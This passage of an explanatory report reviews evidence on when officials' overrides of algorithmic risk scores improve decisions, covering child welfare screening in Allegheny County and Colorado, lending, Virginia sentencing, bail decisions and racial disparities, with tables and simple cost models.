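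Accountability could also make officials overcorrect. If the benefits scandal caused the reversal among civil servants, then officials who feared being accused of discrimination protected the Moroccan-Dutch teacher from a doubtful score but were less careful about the same score for the Dutch teacher.

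## Settings in which overrides improve decisions

In most studies so far, people would have done at least as well by following the score. The best bail judges in the mid-Atlantic city seem to be an exception. The strongest evidence for discretion comes from two child welfare agencies, where workers knew what a caller had just reported and the algorithm used only past records. Results from business are more mixed.

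### How often people improve on an algorithm

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. The experiments measured how well people and an AI system each did alone and how well they did together. In more than 95% of the combined systems, a person saw the AI's answer and then made the final decision.

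On average, people with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than the better of the two alone. The combination beat people alone by 0.46 standard deviations when people were better than the AI, but did 0.54 worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. One research team found both patterns using the same experimental design and equally accurate AI systems.

| Task | AI alone | People alone | People with AI |
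|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Classifying pictures of birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at telling when to trust the AI. That is discouraging for overrides of risk scores, because agencies usually adopt a score believing that it predicts better than their staff. But someone who predicts worse on average can still be right about a particular kind of case. We can't tell from the pooled results whether a caseworker who has just learned something new about a family should act on it.

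The same researchers have since built a self-updating review in which AI agents find and read the studies. In its October 2026 results, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, report much the same pattern for generative AI. People with AI did 0.53 standard deviations better than people alone and 0.35 worse than the better of people alone and AI alone, though the second figure rests on only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons. The review excludes simple predictive models, so it offers little direct evidence about risk scores, but it does show that the shortfall also occurs with newer systems.

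### The hotline in Allegheny County

Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh, runs a child welfare hotline. State law requires the county to investigate every report that meets the legal definition of abuse. Hotline workers decide whether the county investigates the other reports, which mostly concern neglect.

Suppose a teacher reports that a boy named Noah keeps coming to school hungry. A hotline worker records the report and looks up the family in county records, which include earlier child welfare cases and arrests. She then runs the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which the county introduced in August 2016. The tool uses the records to estimate the risk that someone will report Noah again if the county doesn't investigate, and the risk that he will end up in foster care if it does. The worker sees a single number from 1 to 20, which is the higher of the two scores,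 or the highest score for any of the children if Noah has siblings. When the foster care score is 18 or more, the tool labels the investigation mandatory, but the worker can still decide against it if a supervisor agrees.

After the launch, the county discovered that some of the tool's database queries were wrongly returning zeros. If Noah's family had three earlier cases, for example, the tool would count none and show a score of 12 instead of 17. The worker could open the same records and see all three cases.

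De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, calculated the correct scores and compared them with the workers' decisions. Among cases that showed a score of 11 to 15, workers investigated almost 60% of those whose correct score was higher and about 30% of the rest. They seem to have chosen well, since more than half of the families they investigated whose displayed scores were too low went on to receive services, compared with 15% of the others.

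These workers let the tool influence them without following it blindly. Workers who never looked at the score could have produced the same pattern by responding to the call and the records alone. But in their second paper on the data, which has the same main title, *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova found that the investigation rate rose from 65% to 77% for cases that deserved the mandatory label and fell from 61% to 49% for the rest.

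It is less clear that workers could tell when a score was wrong. The errors were not random. Once the county investigated, families whose scores were too low had about 2.8 times the odds of receiving services or having an old case reopened, compared with cases that had the same correct score and no error. Workers may have heard something alarming on the phone and acted on it without suspecting the tool. That would protect the child just as well, and it would mean that workers can limit the damage from a malfunction nobody has noticed.

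The workers may have done worse when the tool wrongly labeled an investigation mandatory. They seemed to investigate these families more often than similar ones without the label, and the investigations seemed less likely to lead to services. There were only 41 such cases, so Fogliato and colleagues treat this as a hint of automation bias. If the effect is real, needing a supervisor's approval may have discouraged workers from correcting the tool.

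This is good evidence that discretion protects families from a faulty score, but it doesn't show that the workers would have made better decisions than a properly working tool.

### Racial gaps with and without the workers

Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues (2022), in *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*, reported that if Allegheny County had relied on the tool alone, the gap between the shares of Black and white children investigated would have been 20 percentage points, compared with 9 when workers made the decisions. The county then sent them better data, and Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022) published corrected figures in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"*.

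| Who decides | Black children investigated | White children investigated | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers, before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 points |
| Workers with the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 points |
| Tool alone (simulated) | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 points |

The last row is calculated as if the county investigated every child with a score of 15 or more, which is 58% of all children and many more than the workers investigated. Fogliato and colleagues made a fairer comparison by having the tool select the same number of cases as the workers did. The county would then have investigated 66% of cases involving a Black child and 51% of other cases, a gap of 15 points. The workers' gap was 9 points, so they still narrowed the gap, but by less than the table suggests.

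Child welfare workers mostly didn't narrow the racial gap on purpose. In interviews, they described looking through parents' records to understand the current situation, while the tool could count the same records against the family. GroupLens' *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022) quotes one worker who said that a person's time in prison a decade earlier "has nothing to do with what's going on today". If old records are more common among Black parents, workers who discount them will narrow the gap without thinking about race.

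But a smaller gap doesn't by itself show that the workers made better decisions. Suppose a tool would recommend investigating 60 of 100 Black children and 40 of 100 white children. An agency that ignored the tool and chose children at random could investigate 50 from each group and have no gap. If it followed the tool in half of its cases and chose at random in the other half, it would investigate 55 Black children and 45 white children. That would halve the gap without improving the agency's judgment about which children were in danger.

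The gap in the tool's choices could reflect real differences in need. If so, closing it might leave some Black children unprotected. The gap could also come from records that overstate the danger in Black families, in which case closing it would spare them intrusive visits. To find out which explanation is right, we need to know what happened to the children whom the workers and the tool treated differently.

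Attempts to measure this have been inconclusive. In the original analysis, 51.0% of the tool's decisions were accurate, judged by the outcomes it predicts, compared with 46.5% of the workers'. With the corrected data, the workers were more accurate, at 50.4% to the tool's 48.4%. Stapleton and colleagues no longer draw a conclusion about which was more accurate. They also object to the standard, because workers weren't trying to predict those outcomes.

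A newer study suggests that the tool also corrected workers' mistakes. *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2026) used data from 2010 to 2020 to compare the county's decisions before and after August 2016. Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan helped develop the tool. Before the tool, workers were 11 percentage points more likely to investigate a report about a Black child than one about a white child. The tool cut that gap by 3.3 points and roughly halved the gap in removals from home within three months. Missed cases and needless investigations, as judged by later removals, became less common for both Black and white children.

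The drop in needless investigations came from low- and medium-scoring cases, and the drop in missed cases came from high-scoring ones. The racial gaps also narrowed mainly among the highest-scoring cases, where the county had made investigation the default. So although workers' freedom to depart from the score seems to have kept the racial gap smaller than it would have been with the tool alone, limiting that freedom seems to have narrowed the gap further. Fogliato and colleagues, whose data end in December 2017, found no clear change in the gap after the county adopted the tool. Their data may cover too short a period to show the change seen in the longer series.

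### A randomized trial in Colorado

*Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) compared similar families whose workers did and did not see a score, which none of the Allegheny studies could do. The study ran in a large Colorado county between November 2020 and March 2022. Teams of about five social workers met to decide which reported families to investigate. For a randomly chosen set of families, the team could look up a score from 1 to 20 for each child. The score estimated the child's chance of entering foster care within two years, and drew on the family's history but not on the new allegation.

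The trial covered 4,681 children. Teams wrote down the score in at least 73% of the cases where they could see it. The score came with no recommendation, and teams could decide how much weight to give it.

Grimon and Mills used statewide hospital records to measure harm to the children. They combined six kinds of visit that can point to abuse or neglect, such as those for injuries or exposure to drugs, into an index. The index was 0.05 standard deviations lower when the team could see the score, a difference that would appear by chance a little under 5% of the time. Admissions for injuries fell by 21%, from about 17 per 100 children to 13, though the statistical evidence for that result alone is slightly weaker. The share of children in the worst 1% of the index fell by 60%.

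These results are encouraging but not overwhelming. The researchers chose the six kinds of visit in advance, but not how to combine them, and they had not planned the analysis of the worst 1%. However, all six became less common, and other ways of combining them gave similar results. In 11% of the cases that should have had a score, the team tried and failed to look it up. Those children fared about the same as children in the control group, as we would expect if the score was what helped.

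The teams apparently made better choices about which families to investigate when they had the score. Investigators found injuries on 11% of the children they visited, up from 6%, and the children whom the teams decided not to investigate had fewer worrying hospital visits afterward. The teams did not investigate more families or shift their investigations toward children with high scores, so their choices changed in some other way.

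Grimon and Mills think the score helped the teams, even though they didn't follow it, by saving them the work of piecing together a family's history, which left more attention for the new report. The teams' notes fit this explanation. Teams with the score more often mentioned siblings and custody, and more often used words such as "new" or "prior" that compare the present with the past. Nearly all of the benefit came in complicated cases, such as those where the notes expressed uncertainty. The researchers can't rule out that any reminder to consider the family's history would have worked as well.

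The trial doesn't directly show that the teams did better than a rule based only on the score, because the law did not allow the county to use such a rule. Grimon and Mills simulated one under which the county would investigate the 30% of children with the highest scores. Even with assumptions that favored the rule, it did not clearly beat the teams.

More direct evidence comes from children with the maximum score of 20 whom the teams chose not to investigate. Later harm to these children was almost 0.6 standard deviations above average when the teams decided without seeing the score, but only 0.1 above when the teams saw the 20 and still decided not to investigate. The teams seem to have had good reasons for most of these overrides, and a rule forcing them to investigate every 20 would have caught few additional children in danger. The groups are small, though, and a drop this large would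 appear by chance about 7% of the time.

The results on disparity are weaker than the results on harm. Without the score, girls, Hispanic children and children from poor families had more harm-related hospital visits than other children, and Black children probably did too. The estimates suggest that the score reduced these gaps by 50% to 80%, but none of the reductions is statistically significant. Earlier versions of the paper reported a highly significant result, which Grimon and Mills traced to an error in how the software did the calculation.

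In the trial, teams without the score investigated low-risk Black children far more often than other low-risk children, by about 60 percentage points, and this gap more or less disappeared when teams had the score. Only 170 children in the trial were Black, and some groups in this comparison had as few as 23. The direction of the result agrees with the later Allegheny study, but its size could easily be wrong. Following the score alone, as in the simulated rule, would have meant investigating noticeably more Hispanic and low-income children than the teams did, with no sign that this would have made those children safer.

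### Merchants and lenders

A company can measure an override by how much money the decision makes or loses. In *Machine + Man*, Costello, Down and Mehta (2019) worked with a firm that supplies credit scores to a large group of lenders. They gave a random half of the lenders a slider in the firm's software for adjusting a customer's score up or down. Sutherland (2021) reports in *Technology is changing lending* that lenders with the slider departed from the recommended credit limits and afterward saw larger falls in late payments and bigger sales orders. Because the slider was assigned at random, the result can't be due to better lenders having asked for it.

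Kesavan and Kushwaha (2020), in *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power*, ran a similar test at a car parts retailer, where merchants could override a data-driven tool. They were more skeptical of overrides, and Fogliato and colleagues quote their advice that organizations "need to reevaluate the value of providing discretionary power to managers". But Fogliato and colleagues also cite the experiment as a sign that overrides can help with some kinds of decisions and hurt with others. They describe another study in which salespeople's judgment was useful for pricing unusual orders that needed individual quotes.

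The strongest business evidence against human judgment comes from car loans. *Rise of the Machines* reports a randomized experiment in which an algorithm earned 10.2% more profit than human underwriters, the employees who decide on loans, and had a 6.8% lower default rate. The two did about equally well on simple, low-risk loans. The humans did worse on risky and complicated loans, the kinds of cases in which the Colorado teams gained most from having a score. The experiment compared an algorithm with a human process, so it doesn't show how well underwriters would have done if they could see and change the algorithm's decisions.

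The underwriters' incentives may explain part of the difference. They did especially badly near cutoffs where their interests were likely to conflict with the lender's, as they might if an employee earned a commission on every loan. Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Value of Man in AI + Man*, found a similar pattern at a company that lends to small businesses, where loan officers did see an AI model's recommendations. The officers added more profit when decisions drew on soft information, which is hard to put in a database, such as an impression of the owner, and less when their interests diverged from the company's.

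### Which conditions go with helpful overrides

The evidence is strongest that overrides improve decisions when people have useful information that the algorithm lacks. The Allegheny workers had the call and the correct records, and the Colorado teams had the new allegation. The small-business loan officers did better the more soft information they used. By contrast, the professionals in the Joint Research Centre's experiment knew little that the algorithm did not use, and more than half of the reasons federal probation officers gave for their discretionary overrides concerned things the score already measured.

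An agency can partly decide how much information its staff will have that the score leaves out. The Colorado agency deliberately kept its score narrow, and Grimon and Mills suggest that this encouraged workers to rely on their own expertise. A tool that also used the caller's account might predict better and leave workers less to add. Nobody has tested whether a broader score and less discretion would keep children safer, so the trial supports this combination of tool and team only in comparison with having no tool.

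As the car loans show, private information alone is not enough for overrides to improve decisions. A complicated application gives an underwriter more to notice, but also makes it easier for her to justify the loan she wants to make. The child welfare workers had no obvious financial reason to prefer one decision over another.

There is little evidence on whether feedback about past decisions improves overrides. Before the tool arrived, Allegheny's hotline workers never learned what became of the families they had decided about, according to Rittenhouse and colleagues. Most had learned the job under those conditions, yet they still made up for many of the tool's wrong scores. Federal probation officers supervise the people they score and so are likely to hear about a new arrest, but their overrides did not identify the more dangerous people. Feedback therefore does not explain the difference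 between the two groups, though it might still help both, since none of these studies varied it.

The time spent on a case doesn't distinguish good overrides from bad ones either. The Colorado teams' gains were larger in cases they discussed for at least 15 minutes, but long discussions tend to be about hard cases, and the score did not make discussions longer. The best bail judges worked in a court where hearings usually took less than five minutes. De-Arteaga and colleagues think it mattered that Allegheny's workers had time to inspect the records themselves. This is plausible, but they couldn't test it.

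The Allegheny workers did well even though the score wasn't visibly wrong. The tool showed only a number, without the inputs that would have revealed the zeros, so workers had to find the missing history in the records or hear about it from the caller. De-Arteaga and colleagues note that showing the inputs could have exposed the fault, or could have persuaded workers that they didn't need to open the records.

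Review by colleagues helps explain the results only if we distinguish between kinds of review. In Colorado, the whole team discussed every case and had to agree, whether or not the decision matched the score. Larger teams reduced some disparities more, though the county didn't assign team sizes at random and the effect on harm was too uncertain to compare. Other agencies required a supervisor's approval only when staff disagreed with the tool. Federal officers needed approval for every override, but uninformative overrides still got through. In Allegheny, the same kind of requirement may have led workers to accept mistaken labels.

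In one experiment, loan officers who were encouraged to question an AI's recommendations made more accurate and fairer decisions than when they accepted the recommendations automatically, according to an interview with the researcher Tian Lu in ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026). An agency that wants its staff to catch errors could therefore ask them to examine every recommendation, including the ones they accept, instead of making them justify only their disagreements.

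## When a departure is not an error

Most of the studies so far count an override as an error if the score would have predicted the outcome better. That test is fair only if the official's sole job is to predict the outcome and the records show it accurately. A judge who keeps a 19-year-old out of prison may know that he is likely to reoffend and still think prison is wrong for him. Arrest records can also misrepresent who reoffended, because they depend partly on where the police were looking. When officials treat two groups differently, only some of the possible causes are prediction mistakes.

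### A sentencing tool in Virginia

The test is most doubtful in sentencing, because judges may weigh blame and rehabilitation as well as risk. As *Punishing Risk* (2018) points out, the creators of risk tools warn that they did not design them for deciding whether to incarcerate someone or for how long. Virginia is an exception, because its sentencing commission built a tool for that purpose.

In 1994, Virginia abolished parole and lengthened sentences for violent crime. To free prison beds, it set a goal of keeping 25% of nonviolent offenders out of jail or prison, and later adopted a risk score to choose them. Since July 2002, courts across the state have scored people convicted of drug, larceny or fraud felonies if they have no violent convictions and the sentencing guidelines call for jail or prison. The original score estimated the chance of a new felony conviction within three years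 of returning to the community. Being under 30 added 13 points, while five or more earlier stays in jail or prison added only nine. If the total fell below a cutoff, the judge received a cover sheet with a box checked to recommend an alternative punishment, which the judge could ignore.

Stevenson and Doleac (2019), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, first tested whether the risk-score cutoff affected sentencing. They compared people who scored just below it with otherwise similar people who scored just above it. Those just below were 6 percentage points less likely to go to jail or prison, and their sentences were about 23% shorter.

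To find the tool's overall effect, they compared people eligible for a score with people who were not, before and after July 2002. If incarceration had fallen by 2 percentage points among ineligible people and 5 among eligible people, they would have attributed the extra 3-point drop to the tool. The tool had no clear effect on how many eligible people went to jail or prison, or for how long. Judges followed only 44% of the recommendations for an alternative punishment and seem to have treated an unchecked box as a reason to be harsher. Sentences fell by about 7% for the fifth of defendants with the lowest predicted risk and rose by about 10% for the fifth with the highest.

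Moving jail time from safer people to more dangerous ones did not detectably reduce crime, although it should have. The share of people with a new felony conviction within three years rose by about one percentage point in the 2019 analysis. In the updated appendix by Stevenson and Doleac (2023), the rise is slightly smaller and could be due to chance. Judges also used the tool less over time. In the early years, 45% to 50% of low-risk defendants got an alternative punishment, compared with 35% to 40% later.

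### Misprediction or mercy

Age was the clearest pattern in the judges' departures. Defendants under 23 were 6 to 7 percentage points more likely to get an alternative punishment than older defendants with the same score and recommended sentence. That difference is large for defendants whose box was unchecked, because only 16% of them got an alternative punishment. Young defendants' sentences were also about 23% shorter than those of older defendants with the same score, even after Stevenson and Doleac accounted for the judge and for a second, more detailed prediction of risk.

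The tool still raised young defendants' chance of incarceration by 4 percentage points relative to older defendants. In a simulation in which judges followed every recommendation, the increase was 15 points. Under other assumptions about how judges would treat low-risk and high-risk defendants, it ranged from about 8 to 16 points.

Stevenson and Doleac think the judges' leniency toward young defendants was mostly mercy. It was a mistake if prediction is the only standard, because young people reoffend more often. But courts have long treated young people as less to blame for their crimes, and every state has a separate justice system for those below a certain age. The judges were also more lenient toward women and unemployed people than toward others with the same scores, perhaps out of sympathy. The second prediction of risk did not help explain which recommendations the judges rejected,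 so there is no sign that they noticed danger or safety that the score missed.

But a judge who wrongly believed that young people were harmless would have made the same decisions. Some judges may not realize how much age affects a score. Prison Policy Initiative's *Breaking open the “black box”* (2018) describes an analysis by Stevenson and Christopher Slobogin, which found that age accounts for about 60% of the COMPAS score for violent reoffending. A judge who sees only "high risk" may take it as a sign of bad character when it mostly reflects the defendant's age.

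If judges had simply underestimated how often young people reoffend, they should have become much harsher once they saw the tool's scores. Incarceration rose only about a quarter as much as it would have if judges had fully complied with the tool. This fits mercy better than ignorance, but the evidence is weak because judges also ignored many of the tool's other recommendations. Researchers could test the two explanations by asking judges to estimate young defendants' risk as well as to sentence them, much as Green and Chen separated the two tasks with online workers. In Virginia, they would also need to ask prosecutors, who negotiate many of the sentences.

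Mercy can lead to more crime. Defendants just above the cutoff were 8 percentage points less likely to face a new felony charge within three years than those just below it, presumably because more of them were locked up. The true effect is probably smaller, since the incarceration rates differed by only 6 points and there was no clear difference in new convictions. A legislature may decide that the added crime is unacceptable, but it would then be disagreeing with judges about what sentences are for.

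Mercy does not explain everything that went wrong with the reform. The score predicted poorly, with an area under the curve of 0.58, where 0.5 is chance. A model that Stevenson and Doleac built with many more facts reached only 0.59. Most departures from the recommendations were also harsher than recommended. Judges refused an alternative punishment to 56% of the people recommended for it. Some of those refusals may reflect a view that the crime deserved jail, and others the shortage of alternatives to prison. Stevenson and Doleac (2024), the published version of the study, reports that strict adherence would have reduced incarceration but lengthened young people's sentences. In one simulation in the appendix, where everyone below the cutoff avoids jail, the incarceration rate falls by 19 percentage points.

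An official can claim almost any aim after the fact, so the aim itself needs examining. For example, Virginia's tool for sex offenders could only recommend longer sentences, by raising the top of the guideline range. But after the state introduced it, the incarceration rate for people convicted of rape fell by 5 percentage points. Stevenson and Doleac suspect that a low score gave judges political cover to be lenient. Protecting one's career does not justify an override, even though the score leaves that aim out.

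The aims of sentencing don't justify the racial differences either. Statewide, the tool did not clearly change the gap between Black and white defendants, though the data can't rule out a relative increase of 12% in Black defendants' sentences. Among the half of judges who responded most strongly to the cutoff, Black defendants' sentences rose by about 17% relative to white defendants'. This was partly because Black defendants had higher scores, and partly because judges were more likely to be lenient to high-scoring white defendants than to high-scoring Black ones. In the 2019 paper, judges followed recommendations for leniency at similar rates for both groups, but according to a revised abstract in the AI Incident Database (2019), they did so more often for white defendants.

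A separate study of more than 50,000 Virginia convictions is consistent with the revision. Tulane University's *AI sentencing cut jail time for low-risk offenders* (2024) reports that the recommendations reduced jail time for low-risk people. But it also reports that judges gave low-risk Black defendants 6% fewer alternative punishments than similar white defendants, and jail terms that averaged a month longer.

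### Where the law allows only one aim

Bail is different because, in the city that Angelova and colleagues study, the law allows judges to aim only at preventing misconduct. A judge there who takes pity on a defendant and releases them, knowing that they are likely to abscond, makes a decision that the law does not permit, even though the judge assessed the risk correctly.

Stevenson and Doleac suspect that bail judges are also reluctant to jail young people, and that earlier research therefore exaggerated how badly judges predict. This is a reasonable concern about simulations like the one by Kleinberg and colleagues, which compares judges with a model across all ages. It does little to weaken the result from the mid-Atlantic city, where most judges also did worse than the algorithm within each age group.

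The findings on federal probation officers are even better evidence of error, because a risk level is supposed to express only risk, while a sentence can also express mercy or blame. People the officers moved to a higher risk level were arrested no more often than people whose level they left unchanged, which counts against the officers' judgment if arrests are a good measure of crime.

### When arrests misstate conduct

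Police do not catch everyone who commits a crime, and they may catch some groups more often than others. If they do, a score built from arrest records will overstate the risk of the group that police watch more closely. A study that checks an official's overrides against arrests will have the same fault.

Suppose a court must decide which of two groups of 100 defendants to release. Leon's group lives in a heavily patrolled neighborhood, and Martin's group lives where the police seldom go.

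| | Leon's group | Martin's group |
|---|---|---|
| Would commit a new crime if released | 20 | 30 |
| Share of those offenders whom police would arrest | 75% | 40% |
| Would be arrested if released | 15 | 12 |
| Recommendation | detain | release |
| Judge's decision | release | detain |

The score predicts arrests perfectly, so the policy recommends releasing Martin's group. The judge releases Leon's group instead. Leon's group commits 20 crimes and Martin's would have committed 30, so the judge prevents ten crimes without jailing more people. But Leon's group has 15 arrests and Martin's would have had 12, so a researcher who looks only at arrests wrongly concludes that the lenient override was an error.

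Let $p$ be the share of a group who would commit a crime and $a$ the share of those offenders whom police would arrest. Arrest data put Leon's group (L) above Martin's (M) when $a_L p_L > a_M p_M$. If Martin's group is really the more dangerous, the data reverse the true order when

$$\frac{a_L}{a_M} > \frac{p_M}{p_L}$$

Here the left side is 0.75/0.40, or about 1.9, and the right side is 30/20, or 1.5. A modest difference in policing can reverse a small difference in conduct but not a large one.

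Whether real arrest data are this misleading depends on the crime and the place. *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense* (Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues, 2021) examined violent offenses in 16 American states from 2007 to 2016. Racial disparities in arrest varied in both size and direction with the characteristics of the crime, and arrest rates differed widely between places. A judge therefore can't assume that a Black defendant's score is always too high, even if it often is. Neil and Zanger-Tishler (2024) note in *Algorithmic Bias in Criminal Risk Assessment* that most research on racial bias in these scores nevertheless treats arrests as an unbiased measure of crime.

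Leaving the decision to officials doesn't remove the problem, because they read the same arrest records. Mayson argues in *Bias In, Bias Out* that rejecting algorithms is at best a superficial answer to racial inequality in prediction. The judge in the example did well either because she knew how the neighborhoods were policed or because she was lucky. A judge who counted Leon's old arrests against him a second time would have made the score's error worse.

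Missed court dates are a useful check on the main finding because the court itself records them, so the count doesn't depend on how heavily the police patrol. In the mid-Atlantic city, about three-quarters of judges did worse than the algorithm on missed dates alone, so the main finding still holds.

The probation results have no such check, and they are weakest for sex offenses, many of which victims never report. Officers moved most people convicted of these crimes to high risk, and some may have committed new offenses that never led to an arrest. But when officers moved someone from low to low/moderate, it was usually for reasons other than a sex offense, and those people were also arrested no more often than the people left at low risk. The Colorado child welfare trial avoids much of this problem because it measured harm with hospital records, which don't depend on whether a caseworker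 decided to investigate.

### What lies behind a racial gap

In *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions*, Arnold, Dobbie and Hull found that differences in risk explained only part of the racial gap in New York's release rates. They call the rest disparate impact, meaning that people who would have behaved the same way were treated differently by race.

The study's figures for New York City are enough for a rough calculation. The first two rows below come from court records, and the third is the researchers' estimate based on lenient judges. The last two rows are calculated by dividing these figures. For example, 56.3% of white defendants were released and behaved, and an estimated 65.4% would have behaved if released, so judges released 86% of the white defendants who would have behaved.

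| | White defendants | Black defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Released and behaved | 56.3% | 46.4% |
| Released and committed misconduct | 20.4% | 23.1% |
| Would commit misconduct if all were released | 34.6% | 43.6% |
| Release rate among those who would behave | 86% | 82% |
| Release rate among those who would not | 59% | 53% |

Judges released white defendants more often in both the last two rows. Weighted by how common each kind of defendant is, the difference is about 4.7 points of the total 7.2-point gap. Arnold, Dobbie and Hull also adjust for the court and period in which each case arose. With that adjustment, their most cautious estimate is that 62% of the gap, or 4.2 of 6.8 points, reflects disparate impact. Other ways of estimating the average risk raise the share to as much as 79%.

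These results depend on the estimates in the third row, but the conclusion is fairly robust. Disparate impact would disappear only if about 52% of Black defendants were likely to commit misconduct, 17 points more than the share of white defendants. The researchers estimate a difference of 9 points. Counting only missed court dates as misconduct gives a similar result. If police arrest Black people more readily for the same conduct, the third row overstates Black defendants' risk, and the true disparate impact is larger.

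Disparate impact can arise even if a judge predicts accurately and applies the same standard to everyone. Suppose 30% of white defendants and 40% of Black defendants would commit misconduct, and a judge releases anyone whose risk she estimates at below 35%. She sorts the files into three groups.

| File | Among people who would behave | Among people who would not |
|---|---|---|
| Reassuring | 50% | 10% |
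| Mixed | 40% | 40% |
| Worrying | 10% | 50% |

A mixed file is equally common among people who would behave and people who would not, so it doesn't help her predict what a defendant will do. She relies instead on the average risk for the defendant's racial group, which is 30% for white defendants and 40% for Black defendants. She therefore releases white defendants with mixed files and jails Black defendants with them. Of the people who would have behaved, she releases 90% of the white defendants and only 50% of the Black defendants. Economists call this statistical discrimination. It is also bias in the sense used here if release should depend on how a defendant would behave. American law forbids bail judges to discriminate by race even when race helps predict risk.

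Economists use "racial bias" only for a judge who holds the groups to different standards or relies on a false stereotype. Suppose that 30% of each group would commit misconduct, but among defendants with mixed files, the judge still releases only the white ones. The riskiest white defendants she releases then have a 30% chance of misconduct, while the riskiest Black defendants she releases, all with reassuring files, have about an 8% chance. Under statistical discrimination, she would release defendants up to the same level of risk in both groups.

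Arnold, Dobbie and Hull use a statistical model of New York judges' decisions to estimate the risk of defendants whom the judges only just released. The estimates were 65% for white defendants and 58% for Black defendants, which points to racial bias, though a difference that large would appear by chance about 5% of the time. The researchers also find statistical discrimination, because Black defendants had a higher average risk. Judges had less precise information about Black defendants, so they relied more on that average. Because the average was still low enough for release, this slightly reduced the racial gap in release rates.

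New York judges received a release recommendation from a six-item checklist, but the study measures their decisions, not their departures from it, so it can't be used to determine how much of the gap came from overrides. It does show that comparing defendants with the same recorded facts can hide part of the disparate impact. When the researchers held criminal history and charges constant, their estimate of that impact fell by 17%. If judges are too harsh about a charge that Black defendants face more often, comparing only people with that charge misses the disparity this harshness creates.

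In Virginia, statistical discrimination does not seem to explain the whole gap. The second prediction of risk in Stevenson and Doleac's appendix included race, so it should capture any real difference in risk between Black and white defendants with the same recorded facts. Adding it to the analysis barely changed the result. Black defendants still received sentences about 12% longer than white defendants with the same judge, score and recommended sentence. However, the prediction was weak, and it left out things that judges and prosecutors knew about each case.

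The racial gap in Kentucky is harder to interpret. Judges there may have held Black defendants to a stricter standard, or interpreted a vague label like "moderate" according to their beliefs about Black defendants as a group. Training judges to apply one standard would help only in the first case. In the second, giving them the defendant's exact score might help more, because they would have less to guess.

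## Rules that change how officials override

An agency might change how officials use a score, without replacing the score or the officials, by telling judges the exact score, attaching or withholding a recommendation, asking for reasons, or requiring a supervisor's approval. There is good evidence that recommendations change decisions, but much less evidence that any of these rules makes overrides more accurate.

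### The same score with a new recommendation

Kentucky's June 2011 law helps separate the effect of a recommendation from the effect of a prediction, because judges could hear the same risk levels before and after it. The law added a recommendation of release without money bail for scores of 13 or less. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright used about 131,000 cases to measure how the recommendation changed judges' decisions.

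Defendants who score 13 and 14 pose nearly the same risk. Before the law, those with a 13 were already 6.5 percentage points more likely to be released without money bail, partly because the judge heard "moderate" instead of "high" and partly because fewer defendants with a 13 had a felony conviction. Both differences remained after the law, but the gap in release rates grew to 12.7 points. Albright attributes the extra 6.2 points to the recommendation. That increase is nearly 40% of the release rate for defendants with a 14, only 16% of whom were released without money bail.

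This estimate may be slightly too high, because pretrial officers did not have to mention the risk level before June 2011. Albright checked the boundary between low and moderate risk, where defendants on both sides got the same recommendation. The gap at that boundary was 7.9 points before the law and 9.9 after, which suggests that judges were already using the risk level in about 80% of cases. Some of the growth in the gap between scores 13 and 14 could therefore come from judges who had not previously been told that a defendant's risk was "high". After correcting for this, Albright estimates that the recommendation raised release without money bail by 4.6 to 6.2 points, or 30% to 40%, for defendants near the cutoff.

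Albright used a figure of 50% for cases near the cutoff in a March 2024 draft, and McKay repeated it in January 2025. In the April 2025 paper, 50% is the unadjusted increase for all low- and moderate-risk defendants, or about 15 percentage points from a base of 31%. The current abstract keeps the range of 30% to 40% for cases near the cutoff.

The recommendation changed judges' decisions even though most were already using the risk level, which suggests it did more than inform them about risk. The clearest cases are people with a misdemeanor charge and a score of zero. Any judge could see that they were low risk, yet their rate of release without money bail rose by about 15 percentage points from a base of 66%. Albright's explanation is that judges could now blame the legislature if someone they released committed a crime.

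That is plausible for elected judges, but the data don't separate the desire to avoid blame from other motives. Some judges may have complied because they thought they were legally expected to, or because refusing now meant giving a reason, even a brief one. The study also doesn't test whether the additional releases were good decisions.

Even wrong recommendations can change decisions. Albright cites a study by Bushway, Owens and Piehl of sentencing guidelines, in which arithmetic mistakes had made some recommended sentences too high or too low. Those mistakes affected the sentences judges imposed. A rule that makes officials follow recommendations more often will therefore also make them follow some wrong ones.

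### When a recommendation is costly to refuse

*Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2022) models a recommendation as a default that officials have personal reasons to follow. If a judge releases someone against the recommendation and that person commits a crime, the judge may face an audit or bad press. She may also feel worse about a mistake she could have avoided by following the recommendation.

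Let $J$ be the cost of jailing someone who would have behaved, and $R$ the cost of releasing someone who commits misconduct. Let $D$ be the extra cost to the judge if that misconduct follows a recommendation to detain. She releases a defendant whose risk is $p$ when $p(R + D)$ is no more than $(1-p)J$, which means when

$$p \le \frac{J}{J + R + D}$$

If $J$ and $R$ are both 1, the judge releases anyone whose risk is 50% or less when $D$ is 0, but the limit falls to 33% when $D$ is 1. Suppose the policy would detain ten defendants who each have a 40% risk of misconduct, given everything the judge and the algorithm know. If $D$ is 0, she releases them all, and on average four commit misconduct. If $D$ is 1, she jails them all, including, on average, six who would have behaved.

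A recommendation to release can have the opposite effect. If Kentucky's law halved the blame for a release that went wrong, $R$ would fall from 1 to 0.5 and the limit would rise from 50% to 67%.

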